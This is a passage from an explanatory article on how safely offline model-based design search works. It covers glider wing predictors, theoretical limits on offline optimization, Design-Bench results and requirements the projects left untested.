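The researchers then simulated the 20 wings at all three speeds. All 60 runs met every requirement, and in 58 of them, all 14 outputs used in the search fell within their margins. The average error was almost the same as on random wings outside the predictor's training data. By contrast, the margins of Thind and colleagues worked on random designs but not on those an optimizer returned.

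Several differences could explain the better result. The glider predictor was extremely accurate, and its training data covered the permitted dimensions densely. The search also picked from an evenly spread list instead of climbing toward the highest prediction, so it had less opportunity to exploit errors. The distance limit may also have helped, because the predictor was less accurate on a challenge set of unusual wings, most of them far from the training data. Its average error was 2.7 times as high as on ordinary wings, and all 14 outputs fell within their margins for only 74% of the unusual wings, compared with 95% of ordinary ones. But Fath Lipaei and colleagues did not simulate the results of a search without the limit, so nobody knows how many of the wings it picked would have failed.

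Twenty wings are also a small sample. If they were chosen at random from the wings the search returns, 20 successes would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 14% of such wings fail.

The final check used Tornado, the same program that had produced the training data. Tornado ignores skin friction and stalling, and the study did not model the wing's structure. The wing with the least drag was 19.9 meters across, close to the maximum of 20. Long, slender wings are more prone to bending and flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration, and the study tested for neither flutter nor fatigue. The wing may have the same kind of flaw as the slender bracket that another search chose, and none of the 60 runs could have revealed it.

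### When the data cannot identify the best designs

A search that stays near its data can't find good designs that are far away, and a search that goes after them has to trust its predictor there. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, analyze how much trust is reasonable. They consider the chance that a predictor ranks a nearly optimal design below a clearly worse one. They prove that this chance is at most the ranking error on the training data, plus terms for the predictor's complexity and the limited sample, plus

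L × (average distance from the nearly optimal designs to the data + other differences between those designs and the data)

where L limits how quickly the ranking loss can change from one design to another. Collecting more designs of the same kind shrinks the sampling term but not the distance.

Lyu and colleagues' theorem does not prove their conclusion that offline search is fundamentally unreliable when the best designs are far from the data. It gives only an upper limit on the error, and the actual error can be small even when the limit is large. In one of their tests, a predictor trained on the worst 60% of designs still located all three peaks of a simple two-variable function, although its ranking errors became more common as the test included points farther from the data.

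Qian and colleagues review stronger results, which prove that some problems are impossible for every offline method. In these problems, no method that sees only a reasonable number of random examples can reliably find a good design, even though a predictor can learn to be accurate on nearly all designs and a search that could test designs as it went would find a good one quickly. Even for some functions with a single valley and values between 0 and 1, no offline method can guarantee a result within about 0.5 of the minimum.

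The difficulty is roughly like that of a combination lock, where a model that predicts failure for every combination is almost always right but useless for finding the one that works. In the problems that Qian and colleagues describe, the best design depends on how the variables fall into hidden groups, and random examples almost never reveal the part of the grouping that matters. No penalty or distance limit can supply that information. A limited search can still pick out the better designs among those already sampled, which is all a quantilizer is meant to do.

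Qian and colleagues also prove that, for some kinds of problem, it is enough for a predictor to be accurate on the designs that the search evaluates along its path. One example is placing ten sensors one at a time, where each new sensor adds less coverage as the total grows. Always adding the most useful sensor guarantees at least 65% of the best possible coverage if the predictions are exact. By their formula, the guarantee falls to 59% if every prediction along the path is within 1% of the truth, and to 30% if within 10%.

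This condition is hard to check in advance because the search path depends on the predictor's errors. Short searches that start from known designs are more likely to meet it, since the predictor has to be accurate on fewer unfamiliar designs.

Benchmarks show that searching beyond the training data can find better designs. Lyu and colleagues tested their method on Design-Bench, a set of tasks that hides the best known designs from the search. One task is to find eight-letter DNA sequences that a particular protein binds strongly. On a scale where the best known sequence scores 1, the best in the training data scored 0.44 and the best that their method proposed averaged 0.99. For superconducting materials, the score rose only from 0.40 to 0.51.

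These scores are weak evidence of safety, because they measure only the best of 128 proposals. A method could fail on 95% of its proposals and still produce at least one good one among the 128 more than 99% of the time. Such a method would suit a laboratory that can test all 128 and discard the failures, but not a company that installs a bracket built from the first proposal.

### Requirements that the tests left out

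The molecule, OLED and glider projects tested whether designs have the properties the search targeted, but none of them made a design and measured it. The table shows what each project used in place of true quality and some of the requirements its researchers acknowledge not testing.

| Project | Stand-in for true quality | Untested requirements |
|---|---|---|
| PairIT | A second predictor trained on the same data | Whether chemists can make the molecule, and whether it is safe |
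| OLEDLM | DFT calculations on 20 molecules per model | Manufacture, stability, performance in a device |
| Glider wings | The simulator that produced the training data | Skin friction, stalling, flutter, fatigue |

Staying near past designs could also help with untested requirements, but only if the past designs meet them. Engineers learn from brackets that crack, but the glider data contain no such experience because a program generated the wings from ranges of dimensions and none of them has flown. A new wing can therefore be close to thousands of these shapes and still be one that no engineer would build.

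Nearly all of the wings in the glider data fail one requirement. Fath Lipaei and colleagues wanted each aircraft to turn back into the wind after a disturbance and to damp its sideways swinging. Only 0.64% of the training examples had the right signs for both, although the researchers caution that the meaning of the signs depends on the software's conventions. They therefore made directional stability one of the search's goals instead of a strict requirement. If they had overlooked this goal, a search that stayed near the data would almost always have returned a wing without directional stability. By contrast, all 16,384 candidate shapes met the requirements for stability in pitch and damping in roll, so a search could have ignored those requirements even with no limit on its distance from the data.

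A researcher could test protection against unspecified failures by hiding a requirement. Carey did this with games, and Laidlaw and colleagues with traffic and insulin simulators, for agents that act over many steps. For physical designs, the researcher would leave a measurable property out of both the specification and the predictor, run the search with and without a limit, and then make and test designs from each. Ten designs from each search would be enough to reveal a difference as large as the one in the original bracket example. Hiding a simulated property would cost less, but it would test only the kinds of failure that a simulator covers.
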